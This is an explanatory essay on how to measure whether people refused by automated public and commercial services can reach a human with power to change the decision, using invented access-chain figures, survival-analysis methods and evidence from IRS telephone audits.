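# Measuring whether people can still reach a human who can change an automated decision

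## What does it mean to reach a human after a service is automated?

Suppose a woman who cleans for three employers applies online for help with her rent. The form has room for only one employer, so she enters the one that pays her most. Software compares her entry with the tax authority's record of her income, finds a mismatch and refuses the application. When she calls the number on the refusal letter, she hears a recording that repeats the decision. Her rent is due in nine days. An official in the housing office could check her payslips from all three jobs and reverse the refusal in ten minutes, if she could reach one in time.

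The cleaner is invented, but services like this are common. In an automated decision service, software makes or largely settles decisions about individuals, or handles their requests before any person does. Tax offices, benefit agencies, traffic fine collectors, banks, insurers and payment companies run such services. An authorised human is a person who can examine the case and change the outcome, not only explain it or pass it on. People in need are those whose cases need an authorised human, whether or not they ask for one. Effective access is the share of people in need who reach an authorised human before the harm they fear has happened.

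People can struggle to reach a human even when software has not refused them anything. In the consumer column *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, Elliott (2026) describes how hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account. The company's chatbot could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time the chatbot repeated the offer. She spent two weeks trying to recover $125, which PayPal returned after Elliott contacted the company for her.

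Legal definitions are often narrower. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, published draft guidance for consultation. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers only decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and are made without meaningful human involvement. A companion chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), excludes systems that only apply a preset rule, such as a shop's list of the payment cards it accepts. (ADM stands for automated decision-making, and the UK GDPR is the country's main data-protection law.) That boundary may be sensible for a legal duty, but it is too narrow for measuring access, since the cleaner's trouble began with a preset rule that allowed one box for one employer.

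### From application to review

In most of these services, a person applies, software checks the application against stored data or fixed rules and produces a decision, and the service sends a notice. People who disagree with the decision or do not understand it ask for help. If the request gets far enough, someone reviews the case.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes the process for Dutch child benefit, starting with the registration of a birth. The municipality sends its data to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit. The agency's system prepares the application, and in a standard case the parents only have to check it. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of applications. Civil servants decided the others, either because the system had marked a fraud risk or because the case had a foreign element and the database held too little information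 about it. When the child turns 6 or 12 the amount changes, and the parents receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it. The Dutch tax authority works in much the same way. Computers decide about 90% of 11 million returns a year, and built-in fraud-risk rules select the rest for officials to handle.

Officials still handle some cases, but the software selects which ones. If a parent's record contains an error that looks normal, no official will see her case unless she reports the error. Zouridis and his co-authors found that agencies rely on citizens to report such errors, through a process that does not always work. Some older systems cannot delete a decision once it is stored as a code in the database, so staff can only add a note that it is wrong.

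*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers took over decisions on Dutch student grants. Before the mid-1960s, an official judged each applicant's talent and need, estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. The first computers stored files and printed letters. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer made the decision and printed it. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. From about 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too. Most contact with the agency was now through a help desk. The agency that collects Dutch traffic fines was at first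 even harder to reach, because its penalty notices carried no telephone number.

The system before automation was unfair. An official might give a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis consider the end of such arbitrary decisions a gain, and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them. They worry, however, about rigid systems that leave no room for the facts of a particular case. Software can reasonably make most of the decisions, but the remaining officials are too hard to reach, often only through a formal objection that an applicant must know how to make.

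### Four kinds of human involvement

An organisation that promises "human involvement" may mean any of four kinds of person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) studies laws that require a person in an automated process, and criticises policymakers for rarely saying what that person should do. It lists nine possible purposes, including correcting errors, giving reasons, taking the blame, slowing the process down and preserving jobs. Several of these do not help an applicant with a problem.

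A help-desk worker can only answer questions, such as what the status of a case is or what a letter means. One of Elliott's readers tried to correct the date of a doctor's appointment, but the staff member kept repeating one scripted phrase. The reader accepted the wrong date and said a bot would have been about as helpful.

A go-between takes down the details and passes the case to a specialist, another department or a queue, so the applicant has spoken to a person but not yet to anyone who can decide. This is useful if someone then picks up the case. In *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, Do Nascimento suggests that agencies count the cases that wait for a specialist rather than a generalist, and asks how many cases staff reassign.

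A sign-off official approves the machine's decisions before they take effect and never meets the applicant. The Dutch grants officials with their button were sign-off officials. So are the officers in the Spanish province of Gipuzkoa who give one-click approval when an AI system called ERREKA is only moderately confident about where to send an incoming document. Such checks may catch errors, though how many depends on how closely the official looks. Crootof and her co-authors describe MIDAS, the system Michigan's unemployment agency used to pursue fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that claimants often did not monitor, charged them with fraud and, if no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were wrong. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers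 may have handled different sorts of case, but a check that lets through that many false accusations leaves many people who still need someone to talk to. In Britain, the ICO (2026) reports evidence, in an impact assessment for its draft guidance, that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

An applicant can go to the authorised human after the decision with something to add, but cannot do this with the sign-off official. The ICO makes the same distinction in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), where "human involvement" means a person takes part in making the decision and "human intervention" means a person reviews it afterwards at the affected person's request. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, have access to the data behind it, and consider any new evidence the affected person provides. The organisation's own spot checks do not meet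 the requirement because the affected person does not request them.

Only this last power, to change the decision, would help the cleaner. A help-desk worker would tell her that her income did not match, and a go-between would open a ticket. A sign-off official would have seen the same mismatch on the screen and very likely approved the refusal. The authorised human can take her payslips and reverse the refusal, so a measure has to capture access to that person. Job titles don't reliably show who has this power. A help-desk worker whose employer lets them correct a record is an authorised human for that purpose, while an appeals officer who may only restate the decision is not.

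Even with better explanations, people still need to reach a human who can change the decision. Scholars of "contestability" study what people need to challenge a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it as giving people information they can use to demand the decision's reversal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that people should also be able to supply facts the system never used, and that if an organisation cannot support a challenge properly, it may be doubtful whether it should automate the decision at all. Even an excellent explanation of the mismatch would help the cleaner very little if her payslips never reached someone with the power to act on them.

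### When the decision was right

Even an accurate system would not remove the need to reach a human, because some of the people who most need one have received a decision that was correct according to the rules and the data the system held.

In the simplest case, a claimant fails to upload a bank statement or misses an interview, and the system refuses the claim. This is a procedural denial, which means the claim is refused because a step is unfinished, not because the claimant is ineligible. It is correct in the sense that the step really was unfinished. Missouri refused food aid in this way to people who had missed a telephone interview. The claimant needs someone who can accept the document late or hold the interview now.

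Disability, illness or unfamiliarity with computers can produce the same result earlier. Zouridis and his co-authors open with the drama *I, Daniel Blake*, in which a carpenter recovering from a heart attack must claim benefits through online forms he does not know how to use. A person who cannot work the form either submits a bad application, which the software correctly rejects, or submits none, which leaves no decision to check for accuracy.

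People may also need a human when an automated system doesn't account for their circumstances. Crootof and her co-authors call the remedy "situational" correction. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that a blood transfusion is available if things go badly. That is true for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows this will set the estimate aside. In the Netherlands, a prosecutor could once reduce a traffic fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. The law no longer permitted this under the automated scheme that Bovens and Zouridis describe. They proposed hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when it produces a plainly unjust result, and a charter guaranteeing that a member of staff would assess a citizen's individual situation on request.

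If every applicant can obtain a personal exception, similar cases are no longer treated alike, and consistency was one of the main attractions of automating. The official who disapproves of students with cars can also act on that view again. Crootof and her co-authors concede that tailoring "is easy to take too far". Two features of the authorised human limit the damage but do not remove it. Reviews happen at the applicant's request, so the official does not exercise discretion over everyone, and the ICO wants the organisation to keep a record of how each review was done.

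### Why the least advantaged come first

People with little money, poor health or a weak command of the official language depend most on these services. A wrong or late decision about a benefit can leave them without food or a home, whereas an applicant with savings can pay the rent during the appeal. They also have the fewest other ways to get help. A better-off taxpayer can hire an accountant. Pollick found a columnist after PayPal's executive office did not answer her letter, but most people in her position will not have that option.

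Automation may also send more of the least advantaged people to the slow part of the service. Do Nascimento argues that software is least confident about people with variable incomes, mixed documents, non-standard addresses or an unfamiliar variety of the language, so their cases pile up in the queue for human review. He gives no figures and presents the link to disadvantage only as a possibility. But he also points out that, as a matter of arithmetic, a system can speed up 80% of cases and improve the average time while the other 20% wait longer than before, which is reason enough to count the least advantaged separately.

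### The ordinary measures

Organisations already collect a good deal of data on automated services, and five measures come up constantly.

- Accuracy is the share of decisions that match what a correct application of the rules to the facts would have produced.
- Latency is the time between a request and the response to it.
- Cost per case is the total cost of the service divided by the number of cases it completes.
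- Satisfaction is the percentage of users who report that they are content with their experience.
- Containment rate is the share of contacts that end inside the automated system without a human, whether or not the problem was solved.

The British government requires its digital teams to track two of these, cost per transaction and user satisfaction. Its manual, *Measuring success*, also requires completion rate (the percentage of transactions that users complete) and digital take-up (the percentage of users who choose the online route). *Measuring cost per transaction* tells teams to include every channel in the total, as well as the cost of helping people who cannot manage online. The list of required measures has no entry for reaching a member of staff.

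Containment rate comes from telephone menus and chatbots, and vendors do not always define it strictly. Decagon, which sells AI customer-service agents, says in its glossary entry *Chatbot containment rate* that contained contacts are those the automated channel has "fully resolved", but it also counts sessions that end without a request for transfer. The cleaner, who listened to a recording and hung up, would count as contained. Cekura, another voice-agent company, warns its customers that a caller who gives up leaves the same record in the log as one who got a perfect answer.

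## How can access to a human be turned into a number?

Containment rate is calculated only from the contacts a service receives, so people who never make contact don't affect it. A measure of effective access has to include everyone in need.

### The access chain

In an example with invented numbers, a benefits office's software decides 10,000 applications in a month. It gets 9,500 right and wrongly refuses the other 500 applicants. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose these 500 are the only people who need a human. A real office would also have to count people who need a human even though their decisions were correct, such as someone who missed an interview.

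The office loses most of the 500 somewhere between the refusal and the correction.

| Stage | People | Share of the stage before | Share of people in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need an authorised human | 500 | | 100% |
| Know that a review exists | 400 | 80% | 80% |
| Try to get one | 300 | 75% | 60% |
| Speak to any person | 150 | 50% | 30% |
| Reach an authorised human | 120 | 80% | 24% |
| Reach one before the harm happens | 100 | 83% | 20% |
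| Get the error corrected | 90 | 90% | 18% |

Effective access is 100 out of 500, or 20%. The office corrects 90 of its 500 errors, or 18%, which raises its accuracy only from 95% to 95.9% (9,590 of 10,000 decisions). With no corrections, it would still report 95% accuracy.

People drop out for different reasons. Some refusal letters do not mention a review, so 100 people never learn of one. Another 100 know about it but do not try, perhaps because they expect nothing to come of it or cannot spend a working day on the phone. Half of the 300 who try never speak to anyone. Thirty speak only to a help-desk worker or a go-between, and twenty are heard only after the harm has happened. The last ten put their case in time to someone who could correct the error but does not.

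Since each stage is a share of the one before, effective access is a product:

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.83 = 0.20

A manager can use the product to compare possible fixes. If everyone who tried got to speak to a person and nothing else changed, the 0.50 would become 1 and effective access would double from 20% to 40%. Letters that told everyone about the review would raise it only to 25%. Both estimates are optimistic, because more callers would compete for the same few officials and more of them would be heard too late.

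Some people skip a stage. A debt adviser may ring the office for a client who has never heard of reviews, or an official may notice a mistake and call the applicant. The office should count these people at the earlier stages too. Otherwise, the count for a later stage could exceed the count for an earlier one.

Measuring the sixth stage, reaching a human in time, requires a date for the harm, which the office seldom knows. The office does know when a payment stops or an appeal period ends, and it can use those dates instead, though they come too late for someone whose landlord acts sooner. *Human alternatives, consideration and fallback*, part of the White House's 2022 principles for automated systems, advises designers to decide what counts as timely separately for each system. Where a system can withhold wages or impose an immediate financial penalty, it recommends that a human be available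 at once or, where possible, before the harm occurs.

### Coverage in public health

Clinic records have a similar gap, because they include the people who came for treatment but not those who stayed at home ill. Tanahashi (1978), in *Health service coverage and its evaluation*, proposed measuring coverage with a separate ratio for each key stage between a service's resources and its intended result. *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar* summarises his five stages as the people for whom the service is available, those who can use it, those willing to use it, those who do use it and those who receive effective care.

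Health researchers still use this model. The World Health Organization (WHO) based a draft handbook for studying barriers to care on it, and *Towards leaving no one behind in North Macedonia* applies the handbook to adults in that country, especially in rural areas and small towns. The access chain has the same design, plus a stage for knowing that the service exists. Most people know that clinics exist, but many may not know that they can challenge a refusal.

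In 2019 WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gathered 98 experts to agree on how to measure coverage of health and nutrition services for mothers and children. *Effective coverage measurement in maternal, newborn, child, and adolescent health and nutrition* (Marsh, Muzigaba and colleagues, 2020) reports the result, a measure with seven steps, one of which is whether the service was ready to help when the patient arrived. A mother who takes an underfed child to a clinic without a weighing scale has made contact, but the clinic is not ready to help. Similarly, a help-desk worker may be unable to change the record, so the access chain counts speaking to a person separately from reaching an authorised human.

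The experts defined effective coverage as the share of the population in need who had a positive health outcome from the service. By analogy, the office's headline figure should be the 18% with a corrected error, not the 20% who got a hearing in time. But people in need include some whose decisions were correct. They may get a prompt and fair hearing and the same answer, so a correction rate does not describe how the service treated them. Marsh and colleagues had a similar problem with routine pregnancy check-ups, because nobody can easily trace a healthy birth to one visit. For such services, they accept a measure of whether patients received care of the right quality.

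When software has wrongly refused someone, though, the office can trace a correction directly to the review. It can therefore report both effective access for everyone in need and the correction rate for people whose decisions contained an error.

Marsh and colleagues consider a single figure best suited to national monitoring, but say districts and individual clinics need the figures for every step to find the bottleneck. Similarly, a ministry could compare its offices by effective access, and each office could keep all seven counts for its own use.

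### What to divide by

Estimating how many people need a human takes separate work, so it is easier for an office to divide by a number it already has on file. Suppose the 300 people who try to reach the invented office make 1,000 calls. In 600 of those calls, the caller hears a recording that the lines are full, and the call ends. This is deflection, which means ending a contact, or redirecting it to a recording, website or bot, before it enters the queue for a human. The other 400 calls enter the queue, and staff answer 240 of them, some from people who have called before. Staff log 125 requests for a review.

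| Divide by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on file | 100 people heard in time ÷ 125 | 80% |
| Calls in the queue | 240 calls answered ÷ 400 | 60% |
| People who tried | 100 people heard in time ÷ 300 | 33% |
| All calls | 240 calls answered ÷ 1,000 | 24% |
| People in need | 100 people heard in time ÷ 500 | 20% |

All five figures are for the same month in the same office, and an annual report could give only the 80% without being false.

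The two figures for calls are answer rates, the share of calls or requests that connect to any human, whether or not that human can change the decision. They can improve while the service gets no better. If the recording ended 700 calls and staff still answered 240, the rate for queued calls would rise from 60% to 80%, but no more people would have got through. Repeat calls can make access look worse than it is. A woman who rings ten times and gets through only on the tenth has an answer rate of 10%, although she did reach someone.

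Most existing proposals use one of these narrower denominators. Code for America's *A New Framework for Assessing Safety Net Delivery*, a scorecard for American benefit programmes, includes waiting times, the percentage of problems that staff solve in one call, refusals for missed interviews and the results of appeals. It also includes an abandonment rate, defined as the percentage of calls dropped before the customer speaks to an agent. One benefits client quoted in it had called every day for several weeks and said the system "tells me there are too many callers and then ends the call". Under that definition, an agency could reasonably either count calls that its own system cut off or leave them out.

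The White House principles ask organisations to publish the number and type of requests for human consideration, any repeated requests, and the mean and maximum waits. Such a report would be useful, but it would leave out anyone who never manages to file a request.

The closest official measure is the access to justice indicator in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. *SDG indicator metadata* (2021), published by the UN's development programme (UNDP), its office on drugs and crime (UNODC) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains how to calculate it. Interviewers ask a sample of people whether they have had a dispute in the past two years, what the latest one was about, whether they took it to anyone who could help resolve it and, if not, why. Disputes over government payments and public services count. The indicator is the number of people who used some way of resolving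 their dispute, divided by the number who had a dispute, excluding those who voluntarily sought no help.

That last condition also affects the figure for the invented office, where 200 of the 500 people in need never tried to get a review. If 50 of them had found work and no longer wanted the benefit, the office could fairly remove them, and effective access would be 100 out of 450, or 22%. If it assumed that all 200 had lost interest, the figure would be 100 out of 300, or 33%. UNDP, UNODC and OECD exclude only people who did not need help, for example because the dispute was simple or they settled it directly with the other side. People who stayed away because they lacked knowledge, money or trust in institutions remain in the denominator.

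The indicator still falls well short of measuring effective access. It has no deadline, so a hearing after an eviction counts as much as one before it. People who consulted a lawyer or a religious leader also count as having had access, even if the person they consulted could not change the decision. The answers depend on what people regard as a dispute, which the three bodies admit varies greatly between individuals and societies.

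No standard measure of effective access appears to exist, and governments have hardly begun to measure the effects of their AI systems. The OECD's 2026 *Digital Government Outlook*, cited by do Nascimento, found that 35 of 36 member countries use AI somewhere in government. Ten report measuring the impact of particular uses, and eight have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about AI in government.

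### Adding time

The 20% in the example does not measure how quickly people reached a human. To measure that, let F(t) be the share of people in need who have reached an authorised human within t days of the decision. F starts at zero and never falls. If everyone faced harm d days after the decision, effective access would be F(d). When deadlines differ, the office counts the people who reached an authorised human by their own deadlines.

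The measured wait for a human has to start on the day of the decision. An office that starts counting when staff log a request leaves out the days an applicant spent looking for the phone number and failing to get through.

People who give up are harder to account for. In another invented case, ten people receive refusals. Two reach an authorised human on day 1, and three give up on day 2. One gets through on day 3, two give up on day 4, and one gets through on day 5, when the tenth is still waiting. Four of the ten have got through, so F(5) is 40%.

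An analyst might instead drop people from the calculation on the day they give up, as if she had lost track of them. Statisticians call this censoring, and it is normal for patients who are still well when a medical study ends. The usual method, Kaplan-Meier, is based only on the people still trying each day. After day 1, eight of the ten people had not reached a human. After day 3, four of the five still trying had not, and after day 5, one of the last two had not. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 by 0.5 gives 0.32, so the estimated share who got through is 68%. This treats the five who gave up as though they had the same chance as those who kept trying, when none of them reached anyone.

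In medical statistics, a competing risk is an event that prevents the event being studied. Martinuka, von Cube and colleagues (2023), in *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data*, studied 618 COVID-19 patients, of whom 40 died in hospital and 578 went home. Going home was a competing risk because a patient who had left could no longer die in hospital. An analyst who dropped those patients as missing data would overestimate the risk of dying there, because the estimate would rest on an ever smaller group of people who were still ill.

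*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains a calculation that avoids this mistake. For each day, it multiplies the share of people to whom neither event has yet happened by the fraction of those still trying who get through that day. It then adds up the daily results. For the ten people this gives 1 × 0.2 on day 1, 0.5 × 0.2 on day 3 and 0.2 × 0.5 on day 5, a total of 0.4, which matches the answer from simple counting. The longer method becomes necessary when refusals arrive throughout the month, because the office has followed some people for weeks and others for only a day or two.

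### What happens in the long run

The gap between the two estimates grows with time. Suppose everyone starts trying on the day of the decision, and that on any day a person still trying has a constant rate a of reaching an authorised human and a constant rate g of giving up. After t days, the share still trying is e^(−(a+g)t). In each short interval dt, a further share a × e^(−(a+g)t) × dt gets through. Adding up these shares from the start to day t gives

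F(t) = a/(a+g) × (1 − e^(−(a+g)t))

*Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) gives the same formula for two competing causes of death. As t grows, the last part of the formula shrinks towards zero and F levels off at a/(a+g). If the analyst drops those who gave up, the estimate becomes 1 − e^(−at), which climbs towards 1 however many people give up.

The invented office's figures fit rates of 0.10 a day for getting through and 0.15 a day for giving up. F then levels off at 0.10/0.25, or 40%, which matches the 120 people who reached an authorised human out of the 300 who tried. An estimate that drops people from the count when they give up reaches 95% by day 30. The true share is only 24%, because the denominator should also include the 200 people who never tried.

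Koller and colleagues say that an estimate like the 95% belongs to a "virtual world" in which the competing event does not exist, which here means a world where nobody gives up. The estimate may be wrong even about that world, because it assumes that people give up for reasons unrelated to how long they would have had to wait. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* describes this kind of assumption as untestable and unjustifiable. It is also implausible for an access queue, since people who hear that the wait is three hours are more likely to hang up. And if everyone did keep trying, the queue would be longer and the rate of getting through would probably fall.

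The two rates are still worth estimating separately, because F shows how people fared, while a and g help to explain why it changed. For example, if the office offered to hold people's place in the queue, g might fall from 0.15 to 0.05, and F would then level off at 67% of those who tried, even though staff worked no faster. Real rates will not be constant, as most people probably try hardest in the first few days, so the formula is better for understanding the problem than for reporting results.

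Some hospitals already record when patients give up waiting. *Multistate model of the patient flow process in the pediatric emergency department* covers 75,591 visits to a children's emergency department, and in 3,471 of them (4.6%) the patient left without being seen. A benefits office could likewise record whether each person it refuses gives up before reaching a human, but it would have to follow people for weeks instead of hours, and most of those who gave up would not tell anyone.

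### Median, 90th percentile and oldest open case

Managers usually want waiting times in days. The median is the time within which half the people in a group reached a human. The 90th percentile is the time within which nine-tenths did, so the slowest tenth waited at least that long. The age of the oldest open case is how long the longest-waiting case has gone without an answer.

In the invented office, the 120 people who reached an authorised human waited a median of 2.8 days, and the 90th percentile was 9.2 days. There is no median wait for all 500 people who needed to reach one, because fewer than half of them ever got through.

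Calculating waits only from successful cases can also make an office look better when it discourages people. If callers' daily chance of giving up, g, doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, only 75 people get through instead of 120. But the median wait falls to 1.7 days and the 90th percentile to 5.8, because the people who would have waited longest have left. Reading the times off F avoids this, because its denominator is everyone in need. At the original rates, 10% of people in need had reached an authorised human after about two days and 20% after about seven, and the share never reached 25%.

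Call-centre records have the same problem on a smaller scale. As *To Wait or Not to Wait* (2018) explains, a call centre observes either how long a caller had to wait or how long she was willing to wait, whichever is shorter. It can't observe how much longer a caller would have waited if an agent hadn't answered, or when an agent would have answered a caller who hung up.

The age of the oldest open case can show delays that the median and the 90th percentile miss. Suppose an office settles 95 easy cases within three days and leaves five difficult ones untouched for two months. Both percentiles, calculated from settled cases, will be three days or less, while the oldest open case will be 60 days old. The figure is crude because it may reflect one lost file, and an office can improve it by closing the file when the applicant stops answering letters. It is worth publishing with a count of cases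 closed without a hearing.

Agencies can also publish the full distribution of decision times. Code for America suggests that they report the share of applications decided within one day, two days and so on, up to and beyond the legal limit, because an average can hide a cluster of very late decisions.

### A proposed dashboard and a pause rule

In a 2026 GovInsider article, do Nascimento listed six things a public agency should display about the cases its AI system passes to staff. He is a mathematics educator and doctoral candidate who was writing in a personal capacity, and he does not report that any agency has adopted the list.

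- The referral rate is the share of cases that the system sends to a person, with separate figures by service, case type, language, channel and area, and by equality characteristics where the law allows.
- The time to the first meaningful human action should appear as a median, a 90th percentile and the age of the oldest unresolved case.
- Reviewer capacity covers the open cases per qualified reviewer, the expected inflow, the number of cases staff actually complete and the share waiting for a specialist.
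- The agency should say what happens during the wait, such as whether a benefit stops, a deadline keeps running or an application can expire.
- The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes.
- Abandonment and repeat referral cover people who withdraw, fail to respond or come back with the same problem.

Capacity figures can give early warning of a growing backlog, even while the median for completed cases still looks normal. If 40 cases arrive each working day and staff complete 30, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 300 cases, or ten days' work, after 30 working days. Do Nascimento suggests a 30-day trial on past or parallel cases before a service opens, to learn how many cases will need a person and whether there are enough reviewers. He also cites the New Zealand Police, though he accepts that theirs was a different kind of queue. The force had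 5,000 non-emergency reports waiting. It began to manage cases centrally and let software route them, which shrank the backlog, and a response that could once take two weeks now took four hours.

The dashboard would cover much of the later part of the access chain, but only from the point when the software refers a case to a person. In the invented office, the software issued 500 wrong refusals without referring any of them, so the dashboard could show a short, well-run queue that included none of those 500 people. An agency would have to add the cases in which applicants themselves asked for a person, and an estimate of how many people needed one but never asked.

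do Nascimento considers one rule more important than any chart. When an AI system refers a consequential case to human review, harmful consequences should normally pause until the review takes place, with possible exceptions for public safety. A person should not lose a benefit or miss a legal deadline because the software was unsure.

Pausing a decision during a review raises effective access, because it postpones the harm. Suppose the 500 people in the example were already receiving a benefit that the software wrongly refused to renew. If payments continued from the moment someone asked for a review until an authorised human had looked at the case, the 20 people who got their hearing too late would have had it in time, and effective access would rise from 20% to 24%. Some people who gave up in the queue might also stay, because they could afford to wait.

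The rule would not help the 200 who never asked unless payments continued automatically after every refusal, and then the agency would also keep paying people it had refused correctly. It also would not help a new applicant such as the cleaner, who has no payment to continue and whose rent is due in nine days. The agency would have to make her a provisional payment or hear her case within those nine days.

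## What do accuracy, speed, cost and satisfaction figures leave out?

The figures organisations usually publish would not show whether the cleaner got a hearing within her nine days. Each covers a particular group, such as the decisions an office made, the calls its staff answered or the customers who filled in a survey. Most people who never reached a human are outside these groups, so the figures can improve while access gets worse.

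Much of the evidence comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, because two watchdogs examine its telephone service closely. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the agency. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation inside the IRS led by Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, helps taxpayers with problems and reports to Congress twice a year.

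### Accuracy

Accuracy can rise while fewer people get wrong decisions corrected. Suppose the invented benefits office improves its software, so that it wrongly refuses 450 applicants a month instead of 500, and cuts the staff who review cases. Corrections fall from 90 a month to 30. Reported accuracy rises from 95% to 95.5%, but the number of people left with a wrong refusal rises from 410 to 420.

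Better software can make up for fewer reviewers. If errors had fallen to 400, only 370 people would have been left with a wrong refusal. A manager could reasonably prefer that result, even though a wrongly refused person's chance of a correction would have dropped from 18% to 7.5%.

Checks on staff accuracy cover even fewer people, because they can only include calls that staff answered. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to a random sample of 200 recordings from five IRS telephone lines. Most callers got courteous service and accurate answers, and the auditors found wrong information in only 14 cases. But in 22 cases the taxpayer reached an employee and still got no answer, because the call dropped, the employee disconnected it, or the employee promised a transfer that never happened.

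In the year to September 2025, IRS staff answered more than 28 million of the more than 68 million "net attempts", a count that includes disconnected calls, callers who hung up and callers who heard an automated message. In the other 40 million calls, there was no conversation with an employee for the auditors to check.

### Speed

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases and each takes ten days. After it automates, software settles 800 of them in two days each, and the 200 that need a person take 30 days each.

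(800 × 2 + 200 × 30) ÷ 1,000 = 7.6 days

The average wait has fallen by almost a quarter and the median from ten days to two, but the one applicant in five with a hard case now waits three times as long. Those cases could take up to 42 days each before the average rose above the original ten days. Of the usual summary figures, only the 90th percentile, at 30 days, would show these longer waits.

Speed figures also depend on when timing starts. TIGTA examined 114 identity-theft cases that the IRS closed in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Biometric Update's *IRS weighs AI triage for identity theft backlog nearing 257,000 cases*. The cases took 655 days on average, including 533 days before an employee was free to start. Of the cases that taxpayers had reported themselves, employees finished 54% within 30 days of starting. Three cases waited more than two years, and employees resolved them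 the day they received them. If the IRS timed cases only from the day an employee received them, it would record those three as resolved the same day.

The IRS's average telephone wait has a similar gap. As TIGTA explained in *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025), the IRS starts a new wait each time an employee transfers a caller back into a queue. If a caller waits 10 minutes, speaks to the wrong department and waits another 20 minutes, the IRS records two waits averaging 15 minutes, though she spent 30 in the queue. In the 2024 fiscal year, employees transferred about a third of calls without resolving them. Some of these transfers were necessary, for example when a caller needed an interpreter. But one taxpayer complained to TIGTA of spending more than five hours on the phone and speaking to nine employees, none of whom could solve the problem.

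### Cost

Cost per case is the easiest of these figures to improve by making staff harder to reach. If the invented office spends $200,000 a month on 10,000 cases, each costs $20. Closing the telephone line might save $30,000 a month and lower that to $17. The office would save a little more each time someone gave up on a review. Cost per case counts only the office's own spending, so it leaves out the days applicants spend looking for help and the rent they can't pay.

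The figure does account for the other work that staff could be doing, which access measures leave out. The IRS's experience with its telephone target, described below, shows that this work can matter a great deal to the people waiting.

### Satisfaction

The IRS invites a sample of callers to take a survey at the end of their call. The Taxpayer Advocate Service objects in *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* that this misses some kinds of contact, particularly unsuccessful ones. A caller who gets cut off or sent to the wrong place may never hear the invitation.

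Suppose the invented office surveys all 150 people who spoke to someone in one month, and 120 of them, or 80%, are satisfied. It then cuts its telephone staff, and only 75 people get through in the second month. Most of them have simple questions, and 64 are satisfied, so the satisfaction rate rises to 85%. But 300 people tried to get help in each month, and the share of them who ended up satisfied fell from 40% to 21%.

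The Taxpayer Advocate Service suggested letting callers sign up for the survey at the start of a call, so that they could still answer it if they were disconnected. It also recommended that the IRS find out why calls end early, but the IRS did not adopt that recommendation because it has no reliable way to tell whether the taxpayer, the employee or a technical fault ended a call. Such calls are probably not rare, since 128 of 831 calls (15%) dropped or disconnected in an earlier TIGTA test.

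Surveys are more useful when they ask about the result of a contact. The IRS asks people who speak to its automated voicebots whether the bot helped with their issue. About half said yes for the refund bot and 40% for the amended-return bot, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). In older research by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, almost 40% of callers felt that one call had not fully resolved their problem.

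### Containment and resolution

Suppose 100 people contact a chatbot. It solves the problems of 40, 35 give up, and 25 reach a person. The containment rate, which includes those who gave up, is 75%. If the company then hides the option to ask for a person and 15 of those 25 give up as well, the rate rises to 90%, although the bot still solves 40 problems.

Companies that sell these systems often prefer the term "resolved" contacts, which sounds stricter, but Decagon's definition still includes people who gave up without asking for a human. To find out how many problems the bot solved, a buyer has to ask what evidence the vendor requires before it counts a contact as resolved.

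The IRS's First Touch Resolution rate, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service describes it, counts a phone call or office visit as a success if the agency has no record of another call or visit from the same taxpayer in the next 90 days. This identifies people who have to call again, but a useless call still counts as a success if the taxpayer then gives up. The rate can also understate the IRS's performance, because a call that fully answers a question in February counts as a failure if the taxpayer calls in April about something else.

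The agency's survey also asks callers whether their needs were met, which helps, but only for those who respond. A public agency can also look up whether a caller's refund went out, or whether her benefit lapsed a month after the call, which may not be possible with a shop's chatbot.

Many automated contacts end well. In the 2026 filing season, taxpayers checked the IRS's online refund tracker about 346 million times. Most probably only wanted to know the status of their refund, and employees could not have answered nearly that many calls.

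### The IRS's Level of Service

For more than two decades, the best-known measure of the IRS's telephone service was Level of Service. The agency once described it, in a plan quoted by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, as "the percentage of toll free callers that successfully speak to a Customer Service Representative", but the actual calculation was much narrower.

Level of Service covered only the 33 telephone lines of the Accounts Management division, which handles general tax questions and problems with accounts. It left out 27 other lines with live staff, including those for people who owed tax. On the 33 lines, it was the share of calls that employees answered, counting only calls that the phone system routed to an employee. It excluded calls that went to an automated response and callers who hung up before they entered a queue.

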